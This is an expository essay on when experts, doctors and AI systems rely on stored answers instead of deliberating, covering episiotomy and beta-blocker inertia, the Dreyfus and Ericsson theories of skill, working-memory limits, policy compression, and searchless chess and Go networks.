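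A doctor who keeps prescribing beta-blockers to these patients may have some evidence for doing so. Chapman (2025) reports in *Conflicting data support selective approach to beta-blocker use post-MI* that in BETAMI-DANBLOCK, a Scandinavian trial with 5,574 patients, 14.2% of those on beta-blockers died or had a serious heart or circulatory problem, compared with 16.3% of those not on them. That is one fewer patient affected for every 48 treated. *The prognostic impact of beta blockers in ischemic heart failure* attributes some of the disagreement between the trials to what they counted. REDUCE-AMI counted only deaths and new heart attacks, while BETAMI-DANBLOCK also counted strokes, heart failure, dangerous heart rhythms and procedures to reopen arteries. BETAMI-DANBLOCK also included patients with slightly weakened hearts.

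Doctors couldn't tell from their own patients whether beta-blockers help. Suppose a doctor gives them to 100 patients and withholds them from another 100, and that the BETAMI-DANBLOCK percentages are exactly right. The doctor should expect about 14 bad outcomes in the treated group and 16 in the untreated group. But chance alone typically moves the difference by about five, so the treated group would do worse in roughly three such comparisons out of ten. In practice, doctors rarely have a comparable untreated group, because a doctor who believes in a drug gives it to nearly everyone. Unlike the clerk with the stamp, a doctor can therefore prescribe a useless drug for an entire career and find out that it doesn't work only by reading about it.

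### Telling the explanations apart

Doctors may keep using a treatment because they still believe it works, or for other reasons. For each reason, the table lists a sign that researchers could look for.

| Reason for continuing | What researchers would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Stored belief in the treatment | Doctors continue when they gain nothing by it, and still expect it to help |
| Payment | Use falls when the fee falls, and salaried doctors use it less |
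| Fear of litigation | Use is lower where patients seldom sue |
| Patients' wishes | Use depends on what patients ask for |
| Slow guidelines | Use falls soon after the guidelines change |
| Reasonable doubt about the trial | Doctors stop for patients like those in the trial and continue for others |

Payment could explain why cardiologists kept doing late stenting. Slow guidelines can't, because the practice continued after the guidelines changed, which took only about a year. Patients' wishes probably don't explain tight blood sugar control, since people in intensive care rarely ask for a particular blood sugar level. But doctors who had seen one trial favour tight control and another go against it had some reason to be unsure whether it worked.

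The economist David Howard chose to study episiotomy, a cut to widen the vaginal opening during childbirth, because it would exclude more of these explanations. Randomised trials from 1984 onwards found that routine episiotomy does not benefit mothers or babies. Howard (2014) points out in *Inertia in physicians practice patterns* that American obstetricians are not paid extra for it and don't have to learn anything or buy any equipment to stop. But the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists did not advise against routine use until 2006, according to *Trends in and Factors Associated With Episiotomy*.

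Interviews suggest that some clinicians keep performing episiotomies because they still expect them to help. In *Health care workers' perceptions of episiotomy*, clinicians at a training programme in Mexico said the procedure was a way to prevent tears and distress to the baby, and thought it riskier to do nothing. They valued it for its expected benefits, which suggests an outdated estimate rather than a terminal value. But people can also give a good reason for something they do out of habit, so interviews alone can't establish why these clinicians continue.

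### Do experienced doctors take longer to stop?

If practice entrenches a belief, doctors who have practised longer should be slower to give up a treatment. Howard and Jason Hockenberry tested this with records of more than 1.6 million births in Pennsylvania. The table shows the share of births with episiotomy, excluding caesareans and births with forceps or suction.

| When the doctor began practising in Pennsylvania | 1994 | 2000 | 2010 |
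|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 or earlier | 42% | 30% | 13% |
| 1995–1998 | – | 23% | 10% |
| 2009–2010 | – | – | 5% |

Howard and Hockenberry (2019) compared doctors within the same hospital and found that the rate rose by 6 percentage points with each additional ten years of age, so differences between hospitals don't explain the gap. In *Cognitive Inertia and Technological Abandonment in Medicine* (2014), they had called the cause "cognitive inertia", meaning that beliefs persist despite evidence against them.

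Experienced doctors also changed, though experience seems to have slowed them. In the same figures, the rate among those who began by 1994 fell by 29 percentage points, though some of them will have retired along the way. In 2010, their rate was only 8 points above that of the newest doctors. In Howard's model, the overall rate in 2010 would have been 6.1% instead of 7.9% if no doctor had been subject to inertia.

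It is also unclear which part of experience was responsible. Older doctors had performed more episiotomies, but they had also trained when the procedure was routine, so comparing doctors by age can't separate the two. If repetition entrenches a belief, busy doctors should be slower to stop than colleagues of the same age who have delivered few babies, but if early training matters more, the number of births should make little difference. The newest doctors' 5% doesn't show that they were more flexible, because most of them probably never had the habit. Doctors who began in 1995–1998, over ten years after the first trials, still performed episiotomies in 23% of births in 2000, so many of them had presumably learned the practice from their seniors.

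Doctors may change faster when they can see how their practice compares with others', which they can't learn from their own patients. Finger Lakes Public Radio (2016) describes how managers at Kaiser Permanente, a health care organisation, compared episiotomy rates in its northern Californian hospitals, first by hospital and then by doctor. They found wide variation and sent the figures to the hospitals. Rates then fell sharply, but they were falling elsewhere too, so we can't tell how much of the drop was due to the comparison.

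### Years in practice and quality of care

Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005), in *Systematic Review*, examined whether doctors with more years in practice provide better care in general. *More experienced physicians provide poorer quality medical care*, in Contemporary OB/GYN, reports that they found 62 evaluations in 59 articles. Performance declined with experience in 52% of these evaluations and improved in only one. Fletcher told American Medical News (2005) that older doctors can easily feel they are doing the right thing because patients like their experience and confidence.

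The review is limited evidence of entrenchment. According to NEJM Clinician, the studies measured too many different things for a standard meta-analysis, and some relied on doctors' own accounts of their practice. Many of the studies judged doctors against current recommendations, which recent graduates have just been taught. A doctor can also fall short of these recommendations by failing to adopt a new treatment, without clinging to an old one. Comparing older doctors with younger ones doesn't show that anyone got worse, because the older doctors may have had poorer training.

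Later reviews found a less consistent pattern. *Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality* covered 52 studies from 2004 to 2020 and found no clear link between experience and overall quality, though more experienced doctors did better on safety, especially in surgery. Heybati, Jacox and colleagues (2026), in *Physician Age and Patient Outcomes*, reviewed 17 studies with 7.3 million patients. Death rates were generally lower among older surgeons' patients, but in non-surgical care they were generally lower among younger doctors' patients. Surgeons may keep improving with practice, while other doctors may depend more on knowledge that goes out of date. But only three of the studies covered non-surgical care, and all 17 had at least a moderate risk of bias.

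## Can experts keep their skills from becoming automatic?

Doctors don't reliably get better with more years in practice, and the psychologist Anders Ericsson thought much the same was true of most professions. On his account, people stop improving when their skill becomes automatic, and the best performers prevent this. Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart held nearly the opposite view, that people become experts by learning to act without deliberating. Their view implies that the best performers rely most on what they have stored, while Ericsson's implies that relying on it too much keeps most people from reaching the top.

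### The Dreyfuses' five stages

*A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1980) draws on flying manuals, interviews with pilots, de Groot's chess research and a musician's account of learning to improvise jazz. The table shows the five stages, with a pilot as the example.

| Stage | What the performer does | A pilot coming in to land |
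|---|---|---|
| Novice | Applies rules to features that anyone can recognise | Reads the instruments and the angle of the horizon |
| Competence | Recognises patterns learned from experience and applies guidelines to them | Sees that the plane is too high or close to stalling |
| Proficiency | Sees which patterns matter for the goal, then chooses an action by a memorised principle | Ignores the land beyond the runway, unless the landing may have to be abandoned |
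| Expertise | Responds to the situation without needing a principle | Has the sense of simply flying, not of operating an airplane |
| Mastery | At times becomes so absorbed that monitoring stops | Stops paying conscious attention to the flying |

In the Dreyfus model, experts have met so many situations that each type brings its own response to mind. A pilot who suddenly reflects on what he is doing flies worse. The Dreyfuses later added an "advanced beginner" stage after novice. *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition* (2021) keeps mastery as a sixth stage for highly motivated people and repeats the Dreyfuses' claim that experts "do what normally works" when nothing unusual is happening.

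Toner, Montero and Moran point out in *Considering the role of cognitive control in expert performance* that the Dreyfuses did expect experts to deliberate when there is time and a lot is at stake, or when something goes wrong. But the Dreyfuses thought that experts then usually examine their intuitions rather than calculate. This fits badly with chess, where strong players choose better moves because they work out the consequences.

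The model also depends heavily on performers' self-reports. Experienced golfers remember little about a putt they have just made, so an expert who recalls no deliberation may have forgotten it. The Dreyfuses anticipated such doubts and argued that experiments distort skilled behaviour. In one study they cite, judges followed published guidelines on bail when they knew psychologists were testing them, but in court they relied heavily on the recommendations of attorneys and probation officers. That is a fair warning about experiments, but it also applies to the pilots, who knew they were being interviewed.

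### How deliberate practice is meant to work

In *The Influence of Experience and Deliberate Practice on the Development of Superior Expert Performance*, Ericsson (2006) accepts that everyday skills become automatic. People often learn to type or drive acceptably in under 50 hours. After that, he argues, they can no longer easily adjust particular parts of what they do, so more experience brings no improvement. He calls this arrested development. In support, he cites a finding that length of experience is only weakly related to job performance after the first two years.

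A plateau can have causes other than automaticity. People may stop improving because they are good enough for their purposes, as Ericsson himself notes, or because they get poor feedback, like a doctor who can't see whether a drug helps.

Ericsson's remedy is deliberate practice, which means effortful training on chosen weaknesses, with feedback, at the limit of current ability. Performers also need detailed mental representations of what they are trying to do and how they are doing it, so that they can find a fault and correct it without disturbing the rest of the skill.

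Fast typists, for example, read ahead of the word they are typing, which lets them prepare later keystrokes. They slow down almost to the speed of less skilled typists when experimenters stop them from reading ahead. To improve, a typist spends 15 to 30 minutes a day typing 10–20% faster than usual. Someone who normally types 60 words a minute would aim for 66 to 72. This forces the typist to read further ahead and shows which combinations of letters cause trouble. The typist practises those combinations in special exercises and then in ordinary text. Once normal speed reaches 66, the target rises to between 73 and 79.

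After this training, the typist presumably produces the difficult combinations quickly and with little thought. Deliberate practice seems to have taken an automatic skill apart and built a better one. Ericsson describes something similar in chess, where players study by predicting each move in a published game between masters and, when they are wrong, figuring out what they missed. With enough study, he writes, masters can recognise a superior move almost at once, while a club player has to work it out.

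Both sides expect experts to respond quickly in familiar situations. Cokely and Feltz (2014), in *Expert intuition*, hold that experts develop their intuitions through deliberate practice and deliberate on them when necessary. The remaining dispute is whether people can still inspect and change a skill once it has become fast and easy.

### How much practice explains

Ericsson's best-known evidence comes from a study of 30 student violinists in Berlin. *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer, 1993) compared ten students who their teachers thought could become international soloists, ten good students from the same department, and ten from the music education department, which had lower standards. The students estimated how many hours a week they had practised alone in each year since they took up the violin.

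*The role of deliberate practice in expert performance* (Macnamara and Maitra, 2019) repeated the study with 39 violinists in Cleveland. This time, the interviewers didn't know which group a player belonged to, and the players didn't know the purpose of the study.

| | Berlin, 1993 | Cleveland, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Best violinists, hours alone by age 18 | 7,410 | 8,224 |
| Good violinists | 5,301 | 9,844 |
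| Less accomplished violinists | 3,420 | 4,558 |
| Share of variance in skill explained by practice | 48% | 26% |

In the Cleveland study, the best violinists had not practised reliably more than the good ones, and at the time they were practising about eight hours a week less. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the first comes from combining the top two groups and the second from comparing all three. But the Cleveland result clearly contradicts the claim that practice separates the best from the good.

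Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald had already combined results from many fields in *Deliberate practice and performance in music, games, sports, education, and professions* (2014). Practice explained 26% of the variance in performance in games, 21% in music, 18% in sports, 4% in education and less than 1% in professions. Overall, it explained about 12%, according to Princeton University's *Becoming an expert takes more than practice* (2014). The 26% for games corresponds to a correlation of about 0.51, so someone who has practised one standard deviation more than average should be about half a standard deviation better than average.

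Some of the unexplained variance is measurement error, because people don't remember their practice hours exactly and performance tests are imperfect. *Beyond Born versus Made* (Hambrick, Macnamara and colleagues, 2016) describes an analysis that corrected for both. Even then, practice explained only 34% of the variance in chess and 30% in music.

Ericsson also disputed what should count as deliberate practice. When a later meta-analysis of sports found that practice explained little of the variance in performance among elite athletes, Ericsson (2016) objected that it left out two studies of individual training led by a coach, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.92. He sometimes counted only practice designed by a teacher, and sometimes included practice that performers designed themselves. Macnamara and Maitra therefore measured both kinds. Practice designed by a teacher explained 23% of the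 variance in performance among the violinists, no more than practising alone did.

These results count against the claim that practice largely explains who becomes the best, but they provide little evidence about automaticity. The Association for Psychological Science's *Becoming an Expert Takes More Than Practice* explains that studies had to measure accumulated practice and performance to be included in the 2014 meta-analysis. They did not have to measure how automatic anyone's skill was. Even if hours of practice had fully explained performance, the Dreyfuses could have replied that long practice is what makes a skill intuitive. The few people who kept control of their skill might also have been the ones who improved, even if hours had explained nothing.

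### Looking for resistance to automaticity

Ericsson describes several more relevant studies. In one, professional singers concentrated harder during a singing lesson, while amateurs experienced it as an enjoyable release of tension. In another, figure skaters spent much of their practice on jumps they had already mastered, but the more skilled skaters spent more time on difficult jumps. These results suggest that better performers train with more effort, but they don't show whether those performers' skills are less automatic when they perform.

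Ericsson also reports that expert musicians vary less than others when asked to play a piece again in exactly the same way, and infers that they have greater control. But musicians following a fixed routine would also vary little. A better test of control would be to ask them to change one thing, such as the emphasis in a single bar, and keep the rest the same.

Expert pilots who had practised a particular emergency in a simulator handled the real one better than those who hadn't. This supports training for specific problems, but it also fits the Dreyfuses' view, because the pilots may have succeeded by having a response ready.

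Researchers could test this directly by taking typists who had reached a plateau and having half follow the speed routine while the others typed ordinary text for the same number of hours. They could then measure how much a second task slowed each group and how easily the typists switched to a different finger for one letter. If the speed-routine group became faster but found the switch just as hard as the others, deliberate practice would have improved an automatic skill without keeping it open to change. None of the studies described here made this comparison.

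### Attention at different levels

Christensen, Sutton and McIlwain (2016) take a position between these two. In *Cognition in Skilled Action*, they argue that thinking contributes to almost all skilled action. Their theory, Mesh, combines cognitive control from above with automatic movement from below, according to a seminar abstract from the University of Oslo (2020). For example, a cyclist might decide how to approach a bend while balancing automatically.

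*Cognitive control, intentions, and problem solving in skill learning* (2022) offers some support from a field study of a mountain biker coping with major changes in technique and equipment. The rider solved fairly complex problems while riding. The researchers argue that the adjustments were too large for automatic mechanisms and too quick for thinking as psychologists usually describe it. But the rider was a learner, so the study can't show that experts ride this way.

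The philosopher Fridland goes further and rejects the split between intelligent planning and unintelligent movement. *Skilled bodily capacities* (2019), a commentary on her work, explains that in her view people also build flexible models of their actions at the level of movement itself. If so, a movement that needs little attention could still adapt to new conditions.

Barbara Montero, another philosopher, argues that experts often think about what they are doing while they do it. With Toner and Moran, she writes that athletes use deliberate control in training, in the routine before a performance, and during the action itself, when they may use a short cue word to guide a movement.

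All these views have to account for the finding that attention to movement can harm skilled performance. Fitts and Posner warned that a golfer who thinks about his muscles before an important putt may lose his natural swing. The finding counts against the idea that experts can safely attend to any part of a movement at any time. It is compatible with planning a putt before the stroke begins, and with thinking in training, when a golfer who is changing her grip can accept some bad putts for the sake of better ones later.

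Cue words may avoid the problem, because a golfer who thinks "smooth" isn't checking the angle of each joint. But Toner and colleagues rely partly on Toner's own experience of golf and on what athletes say, the same kind of evidence the Dreyfuses took from pilots.

Mesh explains the finding best, because it allows attention to help people choose an action but interfere with the details of carrying it out. It also fits Beilock and Carr's results with the strange putter. However, the theory can fit any result if researchers decide only after an experiment which level people were attending to. They would need to predict in advance where attention will help and where it will interfere.

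### Improving a means that no longer pays

Measure (a), the share of decisions that people make without deliberation, depends on what we count as a decision. A tennis player who chooses where to serve also makes many small adjustments during the swing. If we count every adjustment, the Dreyfuses are probably right that experts decide almost everything without deliberation. But they may well be wrong if we count only the choice of where to serve, just as they seem to be wrong about chess moves. The share also depends on whether we include training, when even someone who performs intuitively may spend hours deliberating.

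Measure (d) is how long people persist with a means that has stopped working. The Dreyfuses' account suggests that experts risk persisting too long when nothing looks abnormal. A fire officer may leave a building because it feels wrong, but a doctor gets no such warning from a useless drug. Ericsson's account is more hopeful, because people who are used to analysing their methods should find it easier to replace them.

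But deliberate practice improves how someone does a task by comparing it with a standard, and the standard may be out of date. A chess player who studies by predicting masters' moves learns their preferences, including any mistaken ones. Our clerk could use deliberate practice to stamp forms faster and more neatly, know how each stroke of the stamp works, and still be stamping forms that nobody pays for. Resisting automaticity would have kept the clerk's technique open to change, but it wouldn't have led the clerk to ask whether to stamp the forms at all.

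Keestra (2019), in *Drawing on a Sculpted Space of Actions*, proposes a different safeguard. He accepts that expertise depends on automatic routines and can fail in unusual situations. He argues that experts should therefore plan explicitly and state their intentions for the situation ahead. A teacher, for example, might spell out the aims of a lesson before it begins. The argument is theoretical, and its success in stopping people from using methods that no longer serve their goal would depend on which intention they state. A clerk who says "I'm going to earn some money" may remember that the rule has changed, while one who says "I'm going to stamp these forms" has no reason to stop.

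## Do people store answers because working memory is small, and would AI systems need to?

To work out whether stamping still earns money, the clerk has to hold several things in mind, such as the new rule, the alternatives and what each would earn. People can hold only a few things in working memory. If that is the main reason they store answers, an AI system with more working memory would have less reason to store them.

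### Seven items or four

Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, reviewed experiments in which people heard a list and immediately repeated it. He concluded that people can hold a certain number of chunks, almost regardless of how much information each chunk contains. They could repeat about nine binary digits (zeros and ones) or about five one-syllable words. A binary digit carries one bit of information, enough to choose between two equally likely options, while a word drawn from a list of a thousand carries about ten bits. If people could hold only a fixed amount of information, someone who can repeat seven decimal digits, or 23 bits, should manage just two or three words.

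People can remember more by making their chunks bigger. The sequence 101000100111001110 has 18 digits, too many to repeat after one hearing. Splitting it into threes and giving each possible triple a number from 0 to 7 turns it into 504716. Miller describes how Sidney Smith drilled himself on such codes until he could repeat about 40 binary digits. Smith also gave codes to 20 other people, who studied them for five or ten minutes and improved less than he expected. They were apparently still translating one group when the next arrived, so a code has to become almost automatic before it helps much.

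Later estimates of the limit are lower. Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, argues for three to five chunks and describes Miller's seven as a rough estimate and a rhetorical device. Part of the gap comes from how researchers define success. They usually define memory span as the list length that a person recalls correctly half the time. Chase and Ericsson (1980), in *Skilled Memory*, estimate that people can hold only three or four items almost every time. Cowan also suggests that attention may hold only a few chunks, while other temporary stores hold more but lose it over time. Researchers still dispute how to define and measure the limit, according to *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*.

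When people exceed the limit of working memory, they can still remember the items but lose track of which belongs where. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, had people remember lists of words and then tested them on one word chosen at random. They made more errors on longer lists, but when they made errors, they nearly always gave another word from the same list. Similarly, someone comparing three plans can remember every drawback but attach one to the wrong plan.

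### A runner who remembered 80 digits

Chase and Ericsson trained a student with an average memory, known as SF. For about an hour a day, two to five days a week, an experimenter read him random digits at one per second, and he tried to repeat them in order. After a correct answer the next list was one digit longer, and after a mistake one digit shorter. Over two years, his span rose from 7 digits to about 80, and *Skill and Working Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1982) reports a best result of 82. A second person they trained to use SF's system reached 68.

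On the fourth day, SF explained that he had reached his limit. On the fifth, he started treating the digits as running times, and his span jumped. He was a very good long-distance runner, so he remembered 3492 as three minutes and 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. He later used ages and dates for digits that couldn't be times.

To test whether the running times were responsible, Chase and Ericsson gave SF lists that he could not convert into times. At the start of that session, he did little better than before he had any practice. His average for the day was only 20% below normal because he soon found ways to adapt. For example, 564 is not a valid time, so he turned it into 6:04 and remembered that he had converted it. A few days later they gave him lists made entirely of running times, and his average rose by 27%.

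SF's working memory does not seem to have grown. After three months of practice, he could still repeat only about six consonants. He almost always put three or four digits in a group, and he never put more than four groups in a cluster, because he lost track of the order with more. With four digits to a group and four groups to a cluster, 82 digits make 21 groups and six clusters, which is too many to keep in order, so he had to arrange the clusters into a hierarchy.

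SF stored most of the digits in long-term memory within seconds. When he had to recite the alphabet for 20 seconds before answering, he forgot little more than the last group, which he had been repeating to himself. At first he could recall almost nothing after an hour's session, but eventually he could recall over 90% of the digits.

In 1995, Ericsson and Walter Kintsch extended this explanation to experts in general and called it long-term working memory. *The Role of Long-Term Working Memory and Template Theory in Contemporary Expertise* (Delaney, 2018) explains that experts learn to store new information quickly in long-term memory, together with cues they can recreate when they need the information. Long-term memory then does part of the job of working memory. To do this well, experts must anticipate how they will use the information. In 50 hours, Ericsson and a colleague taught a woman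 who had never played chess to memorise positions, but what she stored helped her only to put the pieces back, not to play. Delaney also notes that the theory is a verbal framework whose predictions are sometimes vague, which makes it hard to test against Gobet and Simon's template theory.

### Knowledge and general capacity

Adults normally have longer memory spans than children, so children who are good at chess can help separate the effects of knowledge from those of capacity. In 1978, the psychologist Michelene Chi found that such children remembered chess positions better than adults who knew less about the game, although the adults remembered more digits. For chess positions, the children's knowledge outweighed any advantage the adults had in general capacity. In a more extreme case, Chao Lu set a world record by memorising 67,890 decimals of pi, but Hu, Ericsson and colleagues found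 in *Superior Self-Paced Memorization of Digits in Spite of a Normal Digit Span* that his digit span was ordinary.

Useful knowledge of this kind doesn't have to consist of stored answers. Rubin, Wallace and Houston (1993), in *The Beginnings of Expertise for Ballads*, had 14 students learn five traditional ballads, one a week. Half learned the songs in reverse order, so an easier song at the end couldn't explain any improvement. After one hearing, the students scored 0.30 out of 1 for the content of the first ballad and 0.50 for the fifth, though the fifth was just as new to them. They had learned how ballads go but couldn't put all of it into words. When they composed their own ballads, they used more than half of 30 typical features but could state only about a quarter of them.

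General ability still matters alongside knowledge. Kellogg, in *Long-term Working Memory in Text Production*, asked 80 students to write about baseball and found that verbal ability and knowledge of baseball each contributed to the quality of their writing. Kintsch, Patel and Ericsson, in *The Role of Long-term Working Memory in Text Comprehension*, treat reading as an expert skill, which would mean that good readers might do well on working-memory tests because they have practised reading. But Delaney points out that working-memory tests that involve little reading also predict how well people understand a text. So practice helps people overcome the limits of working memory only in the field they have practised, and even there some limit may remain.

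### When is it worth thinking again?

Suppose a clerk remembers an answer that has a chance *p* of being wrong, and acting on a wrong answer costs *L*. Relying on memory then costs *p* × *L* on average. Thinking again costs *C*. If thinking always finds the right answer, the clerk should think again when

*p* × *L* > *C*

For example, if checking the rulebook takes 3 minutes and fixing a wrongly stamped form takes 20 minutes, the clerk should check when the chance of error is above 3 ÷ 20, or 15%, so a clerk whose memory is wrong 10% of the time should trust it.

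Two changes make the rule more realistic. First, thinking can fail. If it leaves a 5% chance of error, it lowers the risk by only *p* − 5%, so the threshold rises to 20%. Second, the clerk can reuse a corrected answer. If 50 more forms of the same kind are coming, and the clerk would make the same mistake on all of them, the loss is 1,000 minutes and the threshold for a single check falls to 0.3%. A clerk who considers only the current form will check too rarely.

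A small working memory makes thinking slower, because people have to write things down or start again, and makes it fail more often. But *C* also includes time, energy and whatever else the person could be doing. A fire officer with unlimited working memory would still have to decide before the floor collapsed. So people store answers partly because working memory is small, but they would have reasons to do so even if it weren't.

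Practice can make stored answers more reliable, which favours using them, but it can also make thinking faster, partly because of skilled memory. Suppose a mistake wastes 20 minutes, and practice reduces the chance of one from 30% to 10%. The expected loss falls from six minutes to two. A beginner who needs five minutes to think should do so, because that is less than the expected loss of six. If practice cuts thinking time to one minute, the expert should still think, but if it cuts it only to three, the expert should use the stored answer. The rule therefore gives no general reason to expect people to deliberate less as they improve.

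The rule also depends on knowing *p*, which you can't learn from a stored answer. When a regulation changes and nobody tells the clerk, the true chance of error may jump to 100% while the clerk's estimate stays at 1%, so the clerk applies the rule correctly and keeps stamping. Doctors who can't tell from their own patients that a drug is useless have the same problem, however much working memory they have.

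### Saving effort by ignoring details

People can also save effort by paying less attention to the situation. Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, measure the complexity of a policy by how much information about the situation it uses. Someone who does the same thing everywhere uses none. Their theory, policy compression, assumes that people can use only a limited amount, and works out the best policy within that limit:

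chance of an action in a situation ∝ overall frequency of the action × exp(β × value of the action in that situation)

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to". When capacity is small, β is low and people lean towards the actions they take most often. As capacity grows, they give more weight to each action's value in the present situation.

Suppose the clerk receives three kinds of form equally often. Two kinds need a stamp and the third needs a signature, and only the correct action earns anything. The formula gives these results:

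| Information used per form | Stamps a form that needs a stamp | Stamps a form that needs a signature | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| 0.20 bits | 93% | 47% | 80% |
| 0.45 bits | 96% | 21% | 90% |
| 0.92 bits | 100% | 0% | 100% |

With about half the information, the clerk gets 70% of the possible improvement over stamping everything. Most of the remaining mistakes are on the less common form.

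Lai and Gershman tested the theory with 200 people online, who learned which of three keys to press for each of three images. In one task, one key always earned a reward, whatever the image, and for two of the images a second key was just as good. For those two images, people preferred the key that worked for all three, though it earned no more. In another task, two of the images had the same best key, and people had either one or two seconds to respond. With one second, they used less information about the images, earned less, and more often pressed that key for the third image, where it was not the best choice. Learning models without a limit on complexity do not predict these preferences.

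The evidence that memory load has the same effect is weaker. Lai and Gershman reanalysed an earlier experiment with 40 people and found that the bias towards common actions grew only slightly with the number of images, and perhaps not steadily. Their limit also applies to the information that passes from situation to action, not to the number of chunks a person can hold. In a related study, Liu, Gershman and Bari (2025) found that people's choices best fit a mental penalty that grows with the square of the information used, so doubling the information would quadruple the penalty.

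The formula implies that someone can keep using a means after it becomes worthless. The clerk who uses 0.20 bits stamps 78% of all forms. If stamping and signing both become worthless, value no longer favours either, so the chance of each action equals its past frequency. The clerk would keep stamping 78% of forms, with no stored value for stamping, until a better option appeared. Lai and Gershman's tasks did not make any reward worthless, so they can't show whether people behave this way.

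### Which of these reasons apply to AI systems?

A language model, a program trained to predict text, can take in whole books at once and refer back to any word while it writes. It doesn't need to turn 80 digits into running times to repeat them. The human limit of about four chunks therefore doesn't directly apply to it.

But a model can have every word available and still lose track of what the words imply. Suppose it reads that 40 clerks each hold a different form, then reads a list of 200 swaps between pairs of clerks and has to name who ends up with the blue form. The text doesn't state the answer, so the model must follow the swaps. To find out how much it can track, a tester should vary the number of clerks while keeping the text the same length. If errors rose with the number of clerks, the model would have a limit on tracking that is separate from how much text it can hold. The tester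 should also compare answers given immediately with answers given after the model has written out each swap, because written notes can partly substitute for working memory, as they do for people.

A model with limited working memory would have the same reason as a person to rely on stored answers when a problem has many interacting parts. Even a model without that limit has a reason to use them, because reasoning at length takes more time, computation and electricity than answering at once.

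Training can also lead an AI system to rely on stored answers, whatever its capacity, because it strengthens whatever earned a reward. Suppose that in 990 of 1,000 training cases, a stored answer is the same as the one the system would reach by working out the consequences. Always working them out can then improve its results in at most ten cases, so training does little to encourage it, even if it takes no extra time or computation. If circumstances later change and the stored answer becomes wrong half the time, working out the consequences will be much better, but training will have done little to favour it.

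The more often stored answers fail during training, the less training should favour them. Shiffrin and Schneider's participants, for example, went on searching when the targets kept changing. An AI system might likewise learn to work out the value of a means to a goal, instead of relying on a stored answer, if that value kept changing during training and the system could tell when it had changed.

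An experiment could test whether an AI system relies on stored answers because it has too little room to reason or because of its training. Researchers could give a trained system more room to reason, without training it further, and then make one of its usual methods useless. If lack of room was the only cause, the system should abandon that method sooner than it would with less room. If training was the cause, the extra room might make no difference.

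## Do AI systems rely less on stored patterns as they improve?

Among AI systems, programs that play board games make it easiest to separate recall from deliberation, because their designers can switch off the look-ahead search and see how well the program plays without it. Psychologists can only give a chess player less time and infer how the player used it. The programs always have the same goal, to win, so the results concern stored knowledge of positions and moves and cannot show whether a program would keep pursuing something that was no longer useful.

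### How search becomes recall

In 2017, Google's AI company DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used a neural network, which is a program that passes numbers through many layers of adjustable connections. In a single pass, the network took a position and produced a probability for each possible move, which is a stored link from situation to action, and an estimate of who would win, which is a cached value.

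AlphaGo Zero then searched by following moves to which the network gave high probabilities, applying the network to the resulting positions, and spending more of the search on moves that turned out well. Afterwards, training adjusted the network towards the results of the search. Suppose that the network at first gives move A the highest probability, but the search shows that A loses a group of stones a few moves later. Suppose also that each adjustment closes a quarter of the gap between the network's probabilities and the search's (the numbers are invented).

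| | Move A | Move B | Move C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's first judgement | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Share of the search spent on each move | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| Network after one adjustment | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Network after two adjustments | 42.5% | 47.5% | 10% |

After two adjustments, the network prefers B without any search. The next search starts from this better judgement and can find something the earlier one missed. Training also moves the network's estimate of who will win towards the actual result of each game. AlphaZero, a later program that learned chess the same way, amortized search on a very large scale, playing millions of games against itself according to *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025).

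A stronger network has therefore stored more, but it may still gain a lot from searching. DeepMind's 2017 paper gave AlphaGo Zero an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. By the Elo formula, the network alone would score about one point in 200,000 games against the full program. The formula isn't reliable for so large a gap, but the 2,130-point loss is still far larger than the 100 points Kasparov lost when he played several opponents at once. Kasparov could still think about each move, however, while the network alone could not search at all. AlphaGo Zero depended heavily on deliberation by measure (c), how much performance falls without time to think.

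### Strong chess without search

Later researchers tried to put as much of the search as possible into the network. Ruoss and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had the chess program Stockfish evaluate every legal move in every position. At a twentieth of a second per move, the 15 billion evaluations would have taken one processor about 24 years. They then trained transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, to predict Stockfish's evaluations.

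The largest networks reached a rating of 2895 in blitz games against people on Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. They also played well in positions that were not in the training data, so they had learned more than a list of answers. But blitz gives human opponents little time to calculate, so a network that can't search might do worse against the same people in slow games.

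*Stop Regressing* (2024) shows how much search better stored patterns can replace. It used the same training data as Ruoss and colleagues and tested networks on 10,000 chess puzzles. Ruoss and colleagues' best network had already beaten AlphaZero's network without search, but AlphaZero was much stronger when it ran 400 simulated lines of play before each move. The earlier training method treated one narrow range of values as correct for each evaluation and all others as equally wrong. *Stop Regressing* also gave some credit to neighbouring values, which closed the gap to AlphaZero with its 400 simulations.

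The new network could thus find, without searching, moves that AlphaZero had needed to search for, at least on puzzles. But it still depended on search, which Stockfish had done in advance. If the rules of chess changed, someone would have to run Stockfish again under the new rules and retrain the network.

Stored judgement can also succeed where search struggles. In a chess fortress, the side with fewer pieces arranges them so that the opponent can never break through. A search program may look twenty moves ahead and still find only that one side has more pieces. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, show a position in which their network finds the only move that leads to a fortress and correctly evaluates the game as a draw. They chose the position as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the network does better than search.

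BT4, a newer network from the open-source project Leela Chess Zero, also plays at grandmaster level without search, according to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026). In the study, BT4 won all five games against a person rated above 2100. Five wins by themselves are weak evidence of grandmaster strength, since a player only 200 points stronger than the opponent would win five in a row about a quarter of the time, ignoring draws.

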